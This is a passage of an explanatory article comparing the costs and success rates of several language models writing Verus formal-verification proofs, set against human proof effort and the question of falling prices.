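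The VeruSyn cost comparison makes Sonnet 4.5 look worse value than it is, because drawing hundreds of separate samples is an expensive way to use the model. On the same 560 tasks, Yang and colleagues' figures work out to about $5.35 per task for Sonnet 4.5 with the general coding agent, which proved 83% of them. GPT-5 in their custom system proved about 56% at $0.50 per task, which is slightly better and cheaper than the specially trained model. The VeruSyn figures also count only the price of tokens and leave out the computer time for running Verus on hundreds of candidates.

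A company can run the trained model on its own machines, and the model may improve further inside a coding agent, a setup the team did not try. But the model is not clearly the cheapest way to prove system functions.

### Whether falling prices will solve the problem

Yang and colleagues doubt that developers will spend tens or hundreds of dollars to verify one function, especially if they must pay again whenever somebody edits it. One could reply that falling model prices will soon solve this problem.

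Even in late 2025, attempting proofs with a model cost little compared with human labour. Opus 4.5's 849 attempts cost about $11,600 in total. The human proofs of those functions have about 36,500 lines, close to the total for IronFleet, which took 3.7 person-years. The comparison favours the model, because the IronFleet team also had to design the systems, write the specifications and invent the lemmas. Still, the gap is so large that the price of filling in proofs is unlikely to stop anyone who already wants a verified kernel. The price matters more for ordinary software, where the alternative is no proof at all.

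A lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill. Opus 4.5's input tokens cost 1.67 times as much as Sonnet 4.5's, but each task cost 2.4 times as much because Opus did more work. Developers may also respond to lower prices by attempting harder proofs.

If proofs become cheap enough, a project could discard a broken one and generate another. People would then have less reason to care about a proof's length or style, since the verifier checks it. This could work well when an edit leaves the contracts and invariants intact, but a new proof can be as unstable as the old one. If the failure comes from a bug in the code or a false specification, no correct proof exists. Somebody still has to decide what to do then, and an agent without a spending limit could keep paying to search for one.
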